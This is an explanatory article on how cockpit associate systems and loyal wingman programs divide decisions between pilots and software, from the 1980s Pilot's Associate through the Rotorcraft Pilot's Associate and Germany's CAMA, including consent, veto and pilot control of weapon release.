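# Which decisions get delegated first in cockpit associate and loyal wingman programs

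## How authority is divided between a pilot and a machine

An associate system is cockpit software that tracks a crew's goals and tasks and offers or provides help with many of them, as a junior crew member would. A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed one and carries out tasks its pilot assigns. Air forces and research agencies have worked on associate systems since the 1980s, and uncrewed wingmen came later. The US Air Force's wingman program is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), whose first types are the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. Each of these programs had to settle which decisions the machine could make alone, which needed the pilot's approval and which stayed with the pilot.

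An autopilot is older and much narrower than an associate. The pilot sets a heading, an altitude or a route, and the autopilot moves the controls to hold it, even when the reason for it no longer applies. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999, with Matthew Hannen of Boeing) defines an associate by contrast with such single-purpose automation. An associate covers roughly the range of activities a human expert would. It takes initiative when necessary but generally follows the human's lead, and it coordinates the tasks under way. The paper describes the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army helicopter program. The helicopter's sensors and targeting equipment were sophisticated, but each served one function and did not adjust to what the crew wanted. The associate was a layer of software above them with a model of the crew's tasks, so it could change its help when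 the crew went from scouting to fighting.

A loyal wingman also needs software to keep it flying, plus mission autonomy, the software that decides how to carry out a tactical task such as searching an area. Its pilot sits in another aircraft and communicates with it over a radio link that an enemy may jam, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when it gets no reply from the pilot.

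### Ability and authority

One way to divide the work is to ask whether a person or a machine does each part better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list of eleven such comparisons. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it. People appeared better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better.

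Fitts's group qualified its list of human and machine strengths by writing that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Pattern perception and large memories are no longer clearly human advantages. Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, object to the method itself. They deny that people and computers have fixed strengths to compare, because automating one task changes the work that is left. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what designers do, because designers automate mainly, though not only, to improve performance.

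That defence is reasonable, but it leaves out that some decisions in a fighter may stay with the pilot however well a machine performs. McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a paper from a US Air Force laboratory in the late 1980s, begins with the American aviation rule that the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. McDaniel therefore treats all automation as something the pilot delegates, on condition that it keeps performing acceptably, and can take back at will. He makes an exception for weapons, because the pilot's authority to use lethal force is itself delegated and, in his view, the pilot cannot pass it further down to a machine. His third rule allows an automated firing process only if the pilot gives informed consent to enable it.

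There is also a performance argument for the same boundary. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested an arrangement in which a computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and the paper concludes that objective performance alone supports leaving release with the pilot. The faster responses suggest that having something to do keeps people alert, but they are weaker evidence about whether pilots choose the right moment to fire. They also would not decide the question for someone who shares McDaniel's view, because his rule does not depend on who performs better.

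### Ten levels, four stages

The best-known scale of delegation comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of sharing a job between a person and a computer. By 1982 an Air Force advisory board had included Sheridan's levels in guidelines for fighter aircraft.

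Four plainer terms cover most of the scale. Under *advice*, the machine proposes an action and a person carries it out. Under *consent*, the machine acts only after a person approves. Under *veto*, it acts unless a person stops it in time. Under *automatic* action, it acts without seeking approval, though a person may be able to interrupt it.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
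| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has planned in full | Pilot decides |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Advice |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Advice |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Advice |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | Veto |
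| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Automatic |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Automatic |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Automatic |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Automatic |

The top four levels differ mainly in what information the person receives about the task. For a pilot, the largest step is probably from level 5 to level 6, where the machine no longer needs the pilot's approval to act.

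McDaniel thought Sheridan and Verplank's scale was too narrow for a cockpit because it dealt only with decisions. A designer also has to settle who proposes an action, who consents to it, who monitors it, and who can delay or disable it. He drew up his own scale, from 0 to 10, but its levels do not match theirs. Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale means the machine acts unless the pilot vetoes the action, while on McDaniel's it means the machine needs the pilot's consent, and veto is level 7. If a program reports only "level 6", readers cannot tell whether its machine waits for the pilot.

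A high level also doesn't imply sophisticated software. McDaniel rates an ordinary autopilot at 8 because it runs by itself while the pilot adjusts it. He rates the Space Shuttle's flight control at 1 because it amplified the pilot's own control inputs, even though it used four computers that compared results and outvoted a faulty one.

The autopilot rating also shows the problem with giving a whole aircraft one level. A fighter that follows McDaniel's rules can have an autopilot at level 8 and still need the pilot's consent to fire, and an average of the two would describe neither. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage of each task can have its own level. A missile warning system may automatically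 detect a launch and work out the missile's direction, then recommend a turn and leave the pilot to make it. In a different task, the pilot may select the action and the machine may carry it out.

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate divided authority task by task. When the crew met an enemy, one task was to send a "spot report" on what they had found. As Miller describes it, the pilots could authorise the software to consider three arrangements: the copilot wrote the report, the software prepared it for the copilot's approval, or the software handled it without approval. They could also mark one as strongly preferred. That choice did not commit them to the same arrangement for an attack. A level of autonomy, in this sense, is a named setting that fixes how far a machine may decide or act on a given task.

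### What happens when nobody answers

Consent and veto can look identical on a screen, where the machine displays a proposed action and the pilot can accept or refuse it. The results differ only when the pilot doesn't answer in time, which can happen if the pilot is busy, confused, unconscious or out of radio contact. In McDaniel's definitions, a function under consent pauses indefinitely until the pilot enters "GO", while under what he calls "optional consent" it waits for a fixed period and then acts.

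Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose the machine's proposal is right with probability *r*, and the pilot always answers correctly when there is time to answer. If no answer comes, consent loses the right actions, at an expected cost of *r* times the cost of a missed action. Veto lets the wrong ones through, at an expected cost of (1 − *r*) times the cost of a wrong action. Veto is the better default when

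(1 − *r*) × cost of a wrong action < *r* × cost of a missed action.

If a machine is right nine times in ten, a veto rule, under which it acts unless the pilot objects, is better as long as a wrong action does less than nine times as much harm as a missed one. Releasing a decoy unnecessarily wastes a decoy, while failing to release one when it is needed may lose the aircraft, so it is easy to justify letting the machine release decoys when the pilot doesn't answer. That is harder to justify for firing a weapon, which could hit the wrong people. How often the pilot fails to answer affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better.

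Pilots' stated preferences roughly fit this pattern. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred "management by consent" and most often gave control as the reason. They moved towards "management by exception", in which the automation can start actions on its own, when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. They had some reason to be cautious, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point. These were airline pilots answering a questionnaire, so the results may not apply to combat.

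The calculation overstates the benefit of veto in one respect, because it assumes that a pilot given enough time will catch every error. McDaniel estimated that a pilot continuously watching an automated function can step in within about a second, while one doing something else needs several seconds to notice the fault, work out what has failed and decide what to do. He also listed accidents in which whole crews had stopped watching. In one, an airliner descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a defective warning light. If the veto window is shorter than the time a busy pilot needs, the arrangement is automatic in practice. This is presumably why McDaniel wanted any delay to come with a display of the time remaining.

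He did accept silence as an answer when an automatic function takes over from an incapacitated pilot. The function must first query the pilot and get no response.

### A missile launch in six decisions

Six kinds of decision recur across associate and wingman programs: choosing what to display, protecting the aircraft in an emergency, flying a commanded path, planning and tactics, choosing a target, and releasing a weapon. A single event can require all of them within seconds. In Miller's helicopter scenario, which covers about two minutes, an unexpected threat leads to an evasive manoeuvre, a sensor scan and a report, and then to an attack that involves choosing a position, selecting weapons and engaging.

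In a hypothetical case that follows the same pattern, a fighter with an associate system is flying with one armed, uncrewed wingman. An unexpected missile battery switches on its radar and fires at the fighter. The table gives two possible settings.

| Decision | In this case | Cautious setting | Delegated setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to display | Replace navigation symbols with the threat | Advice: a cue offers the threat page and the pilot opens it | Automatic |
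| Emergency protection | Release chaff, metal strips that confuse radar | Consent | Automatic |
| Flying a commanded path | Turn onto the escape route | Advice: the pilot steers by cues on the display | Automatic |
| Planning and tactics | Choose a route around the battery | Advice: the associate offers two routes and the pilot enters one | Veto: a new route takes effect after five seconds |
| Choosing a target | Decide whether to attack the battery | Pilot alone | Consent: the associate nominates the battery |
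| Releasing a weapon | Fire the wingman's missile | Pilot alone | Consent: the software prepares the shot and waits |

If the pilot says and does nothing for ten seconds, the associate takes no action against the incoming missile under the cautious setting. Under the delegated setting, it changes the display, releases chaff and turns the fighter onto a new route, but does not attack the battery. A single label such as "semi-autonomous" would fit both settings.

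In the last row's delegated setting, machines handle every stage except approving the shot. The wingman's sensors find the battery, and software identifies it and calculates the shot, all without the pilot's approval. Once the pilot approves the shot, the machine carries it out. The pilot does control whether to fire, but bases that decision on information that machines gathered and interpreted. McDaniel asked for *informed* consent, and it is unclear whether a pilot with a few seconds and one screen can give it.

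Real programs have given names to settings like these. Examples include the modes of the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, the forerunner of the Army's helicopter program, and the levels of the British PACT scheme.

### Comparing one program with another

Programs rarely use the same scale, so a comparison has to establish who proposes each action, who approves it and when, and who can stop it. McDaniel held that a level depends only on how pilot and machine interact, regardless of whether a list of options came from artificial intelligence on board, from the designer or from the pilot before takeoff. That is sensible for designing a cockpit, but it obscures who holds authority, because a pilot who authorises automatic action before takeoff has still approved it, only earlier and with less knowledge of the situation.

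How far an arrangement got also matters. A *specified* arrangement exists in a requirement, a rule or a design. It is *simulated* once crews have used it in a simulator, and *flown* once it has worked in the air, even if a safety pilot sat ready to take over. It is *fielded* when operational units have it. McDaniel's sixteen rules were specified, and he called them preliminary. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had got further when Miller wrote about it. Four crews of two had used it in Boeing's full-mission simulator in February and March 1998, and flight demonstrations were due to begin that July. What those eight pilots accepted is better evidence than a design document, but no aircraft was at risk if the software made a mistake.

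## The Pilot's Associate, 1986 to 1992

The Pilot's Associate was software for the pilot of a single-seat fighter. All its planned demonstrations took place in simulators. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (Cox, 2009) dates the program from 1986 through 1992. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the program and managed it jointly with Air Force laboratories at Wright-Patterson in Ohio.

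The Air Force wanted to reduce pilots' workload, which was growing with every new sensor and weapon. DARPA also needed a use for its computing research. Its Strategic Computing program was funding work on speech processing, parallel computers and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's planners outlined three main applications that would use this technology and interest the armed services. These were the Pilot's Associate, a self-driving land vehicle and a battle management system. *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987) lists testing the new technologies as an objective of the project in its own right.

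Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, won contracts for the first phase. David S. (2013), in *I was awestruck by Lockheed's talent and vision*, recalls the meeting at which Lockheed organised its proposal. Specialists in expert systems and user interfaces attended, but nobody answered when somebody asked who would combine their work into one system. He suggested that Lockheed should, since it was the prime contractor. Boeing built a separate prototype for the same sponsors. Pohlmann and Payne (1988), in *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One*, describe four expert systems, the most important of which managed cockpit information.

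### How the software handled a missile site

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) divides the associate into five cooperating subsystems. Situation assessment worked out the state of the outside world, and system status worked out the state of the aircraft. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while a mission planner dealt with their effects on the plan from the pilot's briefing. The pilot-vehicle interface connected these four to the pilot. Some descriptions add a sixth subsystem, an executive that coordinated the others.

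Three Air Force officers, Lizza, Banks and Whelan, describe the McDonnell version in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO research symposium. In Demonstration 2X, which McDonnell scheduled for February 1989, a simulated F-15 flew towards a column of tanks at 200 feet and 450 knots. Soon after it crossed the front line, an unknown surface-to-air missile site switched on its search radar.

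Situation assessment inferred whether the radar was searching or tracking, how soon the aircraft would come within range and how early the site could fire. The planners, which McDonnell had merged, then chose between avoiding the site and evading it, mainly based on distance. This site was far enough away to avoid, so the software replanned the route in, the attack and the route out as needed. It searched a "danger map", which gave each point at 200 feet a score for exposure to known missiles. It first picked a few waypoints, then worked out a detailed route between them, and finally set fuel and speed so the aircraft would still reach the target on time. System status did little in this version except monitor fuel.

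Another site appeared at close range just after the aircraft had attacked. This time the software replanned only the stretch of route that the site threatened. The interface highlighted the most dangerous site on a terrain display and indicated when that site had a good shot at the aircraft. The pilot used the display to judge where the aircraft was exposed.

In the version that McDonnell demonstrated in October 1990, a plan was a network of tasks, some for the pilot and some for the associate. The associate could produce a plan, but it performed only the actions it was authorised to automate.

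### The design rules

Hammer, of the Georgia firm Search Technology, set out rules for the relationship in an unpublished paper of April 1990. Lizza, Rouse, Small and Zenyuh give six of them in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a workshop in September 1990:

1. The pilot is in charge.
2. The pilot may approve or reject a plan explicitly, with little effort, or before the mission, or implicitly by acting. The pilot may also ignore a plan, with predictable results.
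3. Controlling the associate must take less effort than the associate saves.
4. The associate must operate predictably.
5. The associate must monitor the pilot, and not the other way around.
6. The associate must notify the pilot of key mission events, which the pilot defines.

The fifth rule broke with ordinary cockpit automation, which leaves a person watching a machine. An early idea for artificial intelligence in aircraft had made the pilot a systems manager who approved or refused its recommendations. Lizza and his co-authors, who wanted the pilot to be a "warrior" again, write that the program completely reversed this idea because people are badly suited to such work and poorly motivated to do it.

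Their third rule limits how often an associate can ask for approval. Suppose a task takes the pilot *s* seconds by hand, and checking the associate's proposal takes *c* seconds. If the proposal is right with probability *r*, and the pilot does the task by hand whenever it is wrong, asking saves time only when

*c* < *r* × *s*.

If a task takes the pilot six seconds and checking the associate's work takes four, the associate has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to save any time. Even if it is right nine times in ten, it saves only 1.4 seconds per task on average. A designer who follows the third rule will therefore look for forms of approval that take the pilot almost no time. Two are available under the second rule, approval before takeoff and approval inferred from what the pilot does.

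The second rule also does not specify what happens when the pilot ignores a plan, as long as the result is predictable. It therefore permits both consent, where an ignored plan always lapses after, for example, five seconds, and veto, where the plan always takes effect after that time.

### Setting authority before and during a flight

Pilots made many of these choices on the ground. Lockheed's team built a Mission Support Tool that let a pilot set whether the human or the associate would do particular tasks at each stage of a mission, and try out tactics and display preferences. Lizza and his co-authors compare the result to the unwritten "contract" that a pilot and a human backseater develop by flying together. But they thought squadrons or flights would probably tailor the displays and tactics, so some pilots might have flown with another person's preferences.

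Krobusek, Boys and Palko had presented a more formal scheme in 1988, at the first workshop in this series. Each level of autonomy in their scheme sets an "operational relationship", or degree of automation, for every function, according to the definition Emerson and Reising quote in the Wright Laboratory volume. The scheme had seven operational relationships and five modes: Inactive, Standby, Advisor, Assistant and Associate. The pilot could choose a mode while planning the mission or change it in flight.

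The table shows a hypothetical set-up for the three most active modes. It simplifies the seven relationships to advice, consent, veto and automatic action.

| Function | Advisor | Assistant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring up the threat display | Advice | Automatic | Automatic |
| Release chaff | Advice | Consent | Automatic |
| Change the route | Advice | Consent | Veto |
| Fire a weapon | Pilot alone | Pilot alone | Consent |

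A pilot might plan to cross friendly territory in Advisor, switch to Assistant at the front line and save Associate for a missile attack. One command resets the permissions for every function, which helps a pilot under fire. But a pilot who selects Associate because there is no time to approve chaff also stops having to approve routes and, in this example, allows the software to start proposing shots. Setting each function separately avoids this, but it takes longer and gives the pilot more to remember.

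The Pilot's Associate could also take over tasks without a change of mode when the pilot's workload rose, provided that the pilot had authorised this beforehand. Its designers called this adaptive aiding. Lizza and his co-authors acknowledged that the pilot would then not always know who was responsible for what, and they left the question of whether that was tolerable to real-time testing.

### Approval inferred from behaviour

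An associate that infers approval needs a way to connect what a pilot does with what the pilot wants. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) describes a "plan-goal graph", which links a pilot's actions and plans to the goals of the mission. A simple graph might have "survive the missile site" at the top, "fly around it" and "jam it" in the middle, and the actions that belong to each, such as a turn to the west, at the bottom. When the pilot turns west, the software follows the links upwards and infers that the pilot is flying around the site. If it has just proposed a westerly route, it can treat the turn as acceptance and adjust the displays and later legs to match.

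Rouse and his co-authors built the system to give expert recommendations without stopping to question pilots during air combat. Human crews also work this way much of the time. Lizza and his co-authors held that an associate that constantly needed updates from the pilot would be the opposite of an associate, and noted that pilots sometimes tell a weak backseater to keep working and stop talking.

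In this example, the pilot has decided only to turn west. The proposed route also includes later waypoints and, in McDonnell's planner, speeds, fuel and a time over the target. Turning approves all of this only if the pilot knew about the proposal and knew that turning would count as accepting it. A pilot who hasn't looked at the display for ten seconds may know neither. The software would still record an approval, but its next step would be automatic in the terms used earlier.

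The software could fairly often mistake a turn for approval even if it recognised every turn correctly. Suppose pilots accept the westerly route six times in ten and always turn west when they do, and in one of the other four cases they turn west for a different reason, perhaps to look at another aircraft. One in seven westward turns would then not be an approval. That may be acceptable for choosing a map, which the pilot can change back. But a turn would be a poor basis for firing a weapon, and it would not meet McDaniel's requirement of informed consent, since a pilot can make it without knowing about the plan.

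Emerson and Reising use "implied consent" for a different arrangement. In their example, several missiles are approaching, and the pilot sees one and begins a hard evasive manoeuvre. The electronic crew member uses chaff, flares and jamming against the rest without waiting for approval. They base its permission to do so on the team's prior acceptance of the mission's objectives and rules of operation. The manoeuvre shows only that the pilot is busy, and the system does not have to interpret it as a request for chaff. This seems easier to defend than inferring agreement to a route, because the pilot could have considered the rule before takeoff and because wasted chaff does little harm. However, the word "consent" obscures the fact that this is advance permission for automatic action.

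The workshop's participants had doubts about both the inference and the authority based on it. One team reported that researchers did not know how to handle a pilot pursuing several goals at once. Another discussed whether the pilot should have to confirm each transfer of a task. Its members accepted that human crews reassign tasks as they work, but much of that depends on gestures, and "a glance is a high bandwidth channel" that a pilot and a computer do not share.

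At the Lisbon symposium in May 1991, a French participant asked what would become of the pilot's creativity. According to the AGARD proceedings, the reply was that an associate that had lost track of the pilot's intentions should give what support it could and stay quiet until it had caught up. This is sensible when the software can detect that it has lost track, but when it misreads the pilot's intentions without detecting the error, the pilot has to notice. Implicit approval then conflicts with the fifth rule, because a pilot who does not monitor the associate is unlikely to catch the error in time. Notifying the pilot of key events would help, but only for events the pilot had thought to list.

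There was little evidence to settle how serious the problem was. In Demonstration 2X, the part of McDonnell's interface that dealt with pilot intent was only skeletal. The 1990 version could check whether the pilot's actions fitted the active tasks, but it still lacked the planned functions for assessing the pilot's awareness and errors.

### Why it stayed in the laboratory

McDonnell's team had designed its first version for a hypothetical, massively parallel computer, in keeping with DARPA's wish to create demand for new processors. On the machines the team had, one minute of simulated flight took two hours. In the team's June 1988 demonstration, only one of the six mission segments ran on fully integrated software. Lizza, Banks and Whelan blame the design, because its very small rules multiplied the work of matching rules to events and its subsystems had to wait for one another.

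The team rebuilt much of the system in five months, with larger rules, more conventional code and subsystems that ran independently. The new version ran in real time, but the three officers caution that it lacked depth in many areas and relied on danger maps that took several minutes to compute before the simulation began. By October 1990 the software could update the map during the flight. Lockheed's system ran about six times slower than real time in both its second and third demonstrations. Trials at that speed could test the quality of the plans, but not whether a pilot in a fast-moving fight would lose track of who was doing what.

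After the second demonstrations, DARPA changed direction and told the teams to design for processors in an existing or planned aircraft. The program had begun as a test of what artificial intelligence could do for a pilot, but the teams now had to use whatever technique produced the required behaviour. Another lesson was that even a perfect route is useless if it comes after the missile arrives, so McDonnell's later prototypes tried to give the best answer when there was enough time and an acceptable one when there wasn't.

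Lockheed's lessons were more about people. In AGARD's *Knowledge Based Functions in Aerospace Systems*, the team credits rapid prototyping with showing pilots how the associate worked and giving them many chances to improve its requirements. A standing group of aviators, the Operational Task Force, also advised the designers on what the associate should do and how. Geddes (1991) describes how the team made testing part of development from the start, using digital combat simulations, tests of separate software units and trials with people at the controls.

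This work did not put the system into an operational aircraft. In 1990, Lizza and his co-authors expected a flight test within five to seven years if the second phase succeeded. That phase began early that year and was to end with a piloted, full-mission demonstration in real time. The developers ultimately intended to use Ada, but the tools for running it across several processors were immature, so they were rewriting the software in C++.

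Edward Gliatti of Wright Laboratory, who evaluated the Lisbon symposium, judged that pilot aids were still too complex and too dependent on laboratory computers for operational use. They lacked onboard real-time processors, and engineers needed better ways to prove that the software worked. He also expected that designers would have to introduce the aids gradually to win pilots' confidence.

The recorded obstacles were mostly technical, and the program reached them before anyone had settled the question of authority. One workshop team thought that research alone would not settle it. The team wrote that aircrew naturally worried about losing control, but that nobody could expect the pilot to be in control in all circumstances, and that policymakers would also have to address the matter.

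### Who held the six decisions

The associate had the most freedom over displays. In McDonnell's 1990 version, the interface determined what information each task required and scheduled it on the screens by priority, taking into account what the pilot had explicitly selected. The software planned routes and attacks, and the pilot approved them in any of the ways the second rule allowed.

The designers had larger ambitions for emergencies than they demonstrated. Lizza and his co-authors thought that a fully developed associate would probably take over from a disabled pilot and keep the aircraft safely in the mission until the pilot recovered. They recognised that this could make the aircraft autonomous, especially as the second and third demonstrations had needed little pilot action to complete difficult missions, but they thought it more likely that piloted aircraft would one day fly with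 semi-autonomous ones.

People supplied the targets. In Demonstration 2X, a message over the data link redirected the aircraft to a new column of tanks, and the associate planned the attack. The associate also set up the sensors, but its designers intended the pilot to concentrate on flying and using the weapons.

| Decision | Who held it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| What to display | The associate, automatically, with the pilot able to select displays | Simulated |
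| Emergency protection | The associate, under permission given in advance | Proposed |
| Flying a commanded path | The pilot, along a route from the associate | Simulated |
| Planning and tactics | The associate proposed, and the pilot approved explicitly, in advance or by acting | Planning simulated; approval rules specified |
| Choosing a target | People, including commanders outside the cockpit | Simulated |
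| Releasing a weapon | The pilot, after the associate had prepared the attack | Simulated |

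## Associate systems of the 1990s in the United States, Germany and Britain

The Pilot's Associate could interpret a pilot's turning the aircraft as approval of a whole plan without the pilot knowing. Programs that followed in the 1990s dealt with this weakness in different ways. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also inferred what its crew was doing, but displayed the inference so the crew could correct it. A German system for transport aircraft, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), compared the pilot's actions with expected ones and tried to distinguish changes of plan from mistakes. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, for fast jets, relied mainly on permissions the pilot set before takeoff.

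### How the helicopter's software would divide a task

The Army funded the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate through a five-year, $80 million contract, which Miller describes as the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. The system's Cockpit Information Manager controlled what the two pilots saw, and its designers also meant it to divide tasks between the pilots and the automation. It used a "task network", a model of everything a crew could do in the aircraft, including alternative ways to do each task. During a flight, tasks became expected, active or complete in response to the pilots' actions and outside events.

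Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the software worked out a new arrangement for the cockpit. For each task that had not yet started, it picked a division of the work from a list of permitted ones. It then looked up what information each person would need and assigned that information to the screens and audio channels. It estimated the pilots' workload and scored the whole arrangement, with penalties for missing information, unnecessary changes to the screens and anything the pilots would not expect. If there was time, it looked for an arrangement with a better score, and when time ran out it used the best one it had found. Most of these recalculations changed nothing that the crew could see.

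For the spot report on an enemy contact, the permitted list could include all three arrangements described earlier, and the software weighed any preference the crew had marked against benefits such as lower workload. In an example with invented penalties, the crew permits all three arrangements but prefers that the copilot write the report, and the software would choose the arrangement with the lowest total penalty.

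| Division of the task | Penalty for ignoring the preference | Workload penalty, quiet / under fire | Total, quiet / under fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot writes the report | 0 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| Software prepares it, copilot approves | 3 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 6 |
| Software handles it alone | 5 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 |

When things are quiet, the copilot writes the report, as the crew prefers. Under fire, the software sends it without asking for approval. A crew that always wants to see a report before it goes out has to remove that last option from the list, and the software will then prepare the report for approval when the copilot is busy. A preference influences what the software does, but only the list limits it. The choice of who does the task is automatic in either case, although the crew has approved every possible outcome in advance.

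The software also had to identify the crew's current task. Sensors could detect a missile radar but not small-arms fire, so the software looked for patterns in the pilots' manoeuvres, radio calls and handling of the weapons. If these resembled a response to enemy contact, it treated contact as the current task even if no sensor had detected an enemy.

Earlier associates had not displayed such inferences to the crew. The helicopter had four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel, with text showing the inferred phase of the mission and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter the right task. The buttons gave the crew something to monitor, which the Pilot's Associate's design rules had tried to avoid, but four short lines of text are much easier to check than a complete route.

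### Eight pilots in a simulator

The eight pilots who tested the system at Boeing in early 1998 averaged about eleven hours of simulator training and fourteen hours of classroom training. Each crew of two then flew fourteen short scenarios and four full missions of an hour to an hour and a half. They flew half of these with the associate and half with the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment but without the software that integrated them.

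This comparison is more useful than one with an ordinary helicopter, because better sensors alone could reduce workload. The program studied the equipment in a separate simulation. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) reports that four crews flew with either the advanced package or a baseline package that had less equipment and shorter sensor ranges.

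In the associate trial, pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about burdens such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. The average score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it. The time pressure rating fell from 62 to 46. Pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective with the associate on a five-point scale, although the questionnaire's performance rating showed no reliable difference. Miller suggests that pilots may have judged themselves by how well they thought they should have done with the cockpit they had.

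The pilots tolerated the software's mistakes. They said that it "frequently" recognised a response to enemy contact when it should have, but that it also triggered that task when they meant to fly on past the threat, at a rate they put between "seldom" and "now and then". They overrode or corrected the displays about as often. Three of the four display functions in the trial met the team's preset standard, an average usefulness rating of 3.5 out of 5. Pilots could turn off any function before or during a mission, but all eight left every function on throughout their full missions.

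These are good results for a first trial, but they are mostly opinions. The developers ran the test, the pilots knew when they had the associate, and the team had not finished analysing the objective performance data when Miller wrote. Pilots may also have left settings alone because that took less effort than changing them. But these were long missions against a simulated enemy, and a pilot would have had good reason to turn off a map that kept zooming to the wrong place.

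A bigger limitation is that the pilots never experienced the division of tasks described above, because the team left task allocation out of the simulation due to "time and budget constraints". The team also built intent estimation for only one task, the response to enemy contact. The pilots' acceptance therefore applies to software that selected pages, removed clutter, positioned windows and adjusted the map.

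A false alarm rate that pilots tolerate when the software only changes the map could be far too high when it also sends radio messages. If the software wrongly concludes that the crew is responding to a threat, it replaces the map's navigation symbols with threat symbols, and the pilot has to change them back. If the crew has also allowed it to send spot reports on its own, it could make the same mistake and send headquarters a report of a contact that the crew had decided to ignore. Other units might act on the report before either pilot noticed.

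### What flew in the Apache

The associate flew, unlike the earlier Pilot's Associate. Boeing (1998) planned six months of flight tests in a modified AH-64D Apache Longbow, with full demonstrations in January and February 1999 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The first flight was in October 1998. According to FlightGlobal, it tested how the special cockpit worked with the helicopter, and included sideways and backwards flight and a top speed of 155 knots. Such tests establish that the modified aircraft flies properly, which is necessary before anyone can judge the associate.

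The public demonstration took place in the summer of 1999, later than planned. Boeing (1999) said in July that the prototype had flown for more than 90 hours and would fly for about 50 more. By October, Boeing (1999) had reported more than 91 sorties in two months of testing at Yuma, and more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August. Journalists and government officials went to Yuma to fly in the helicopter.

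The system Boeing demonstrated combined data from sensors, satellites, radio messages and the crew into one picture of friendly and enemy forces. It kept checking whether changes in that picture affected the route and mission plans, and it planned positions for reconnaissance and attack. It also managed sensors, communications and weapons. Each crew member had three large colour displays and could give spoken commands.

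It is less clear whether the software ever decided in flight who would do a task. Boeing said that pilots would be able to "automatically control varying levels of mission activity", including planning and the management of subsystems. That could mean task allocation, or just as easily that a pilot could switch an automatic function on or off. Boeing's announcements are good evidence that crews flew with the planning and data fusion software. They don't show that the software decided whether the copilot or the computer would write the spot report, and they give no results on how pilots used the software.

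Boeing acknowledged in July that the technology needed more testing before it could be fielded. It also said the technology was part of the uncrewed combat aircraft it was developing with DARPA for the Air Force.

### Errors and intentions in the German system

The helicopter's software treated unexpected behaviour as a sign that the crew either was still following the mission plan or had started on another. CAMA could also treat it as a mistake by the pilot.

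The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich developed CAMA with DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, the electronics company ESG and the German aerospace research centre DLR. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) bases CAMA's design on two requirements from a 1993 paper by Onken about CASSY, an earlier cockpit assistant. First, the system had to guide the crew's attention to the objectively most urgent task. Second, if the crew was still overloaded, the system had to turn the situation automatically into one that the crew could handle normally.

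CAMA had two models of what a pilot should be doing, one based on flight handbooks and air traffic regulations and one that adapted to the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot's behaviour differed from what these models predicted, the software compared it with the mission goals and flight plan, and classified the difference as an error or an intention. CAMA warned the pilot of errors and proposed corrections, and it changed its own plan to match intentions.

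Suppose the plan is to turn north at a waypoint, and the pilot flies straight on. If a missile site has just appeared to the north, the pilot is probably avoiding it, so CAMA should plan a new route from the aircraft's current heading. If nothing in the situation explains the missed turn, CAMA should warn the pilot and propose turning. The pilot doesn't have to explain anything to the computer in either case. Lenz and Onken call this implicit communication.

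How well this works depends on the kind of mistake the software makes. If a pilot deviates from the plan 100 times, 80 times intentionally and 20 times in error, and the software classifies 90% of each correctly, it issues 26 warnings, eight of them unnecessary, and mistakes two errors for intentions. The unnecessary warnings are annoying, and pilots may start to ignore warnings if nearly a third are wrong. The two missed errors are more dangerous. The better CAMA is at accommodating pilots, the more easily it can change its plan to match a pilot's mistake, and it then gives no warning.

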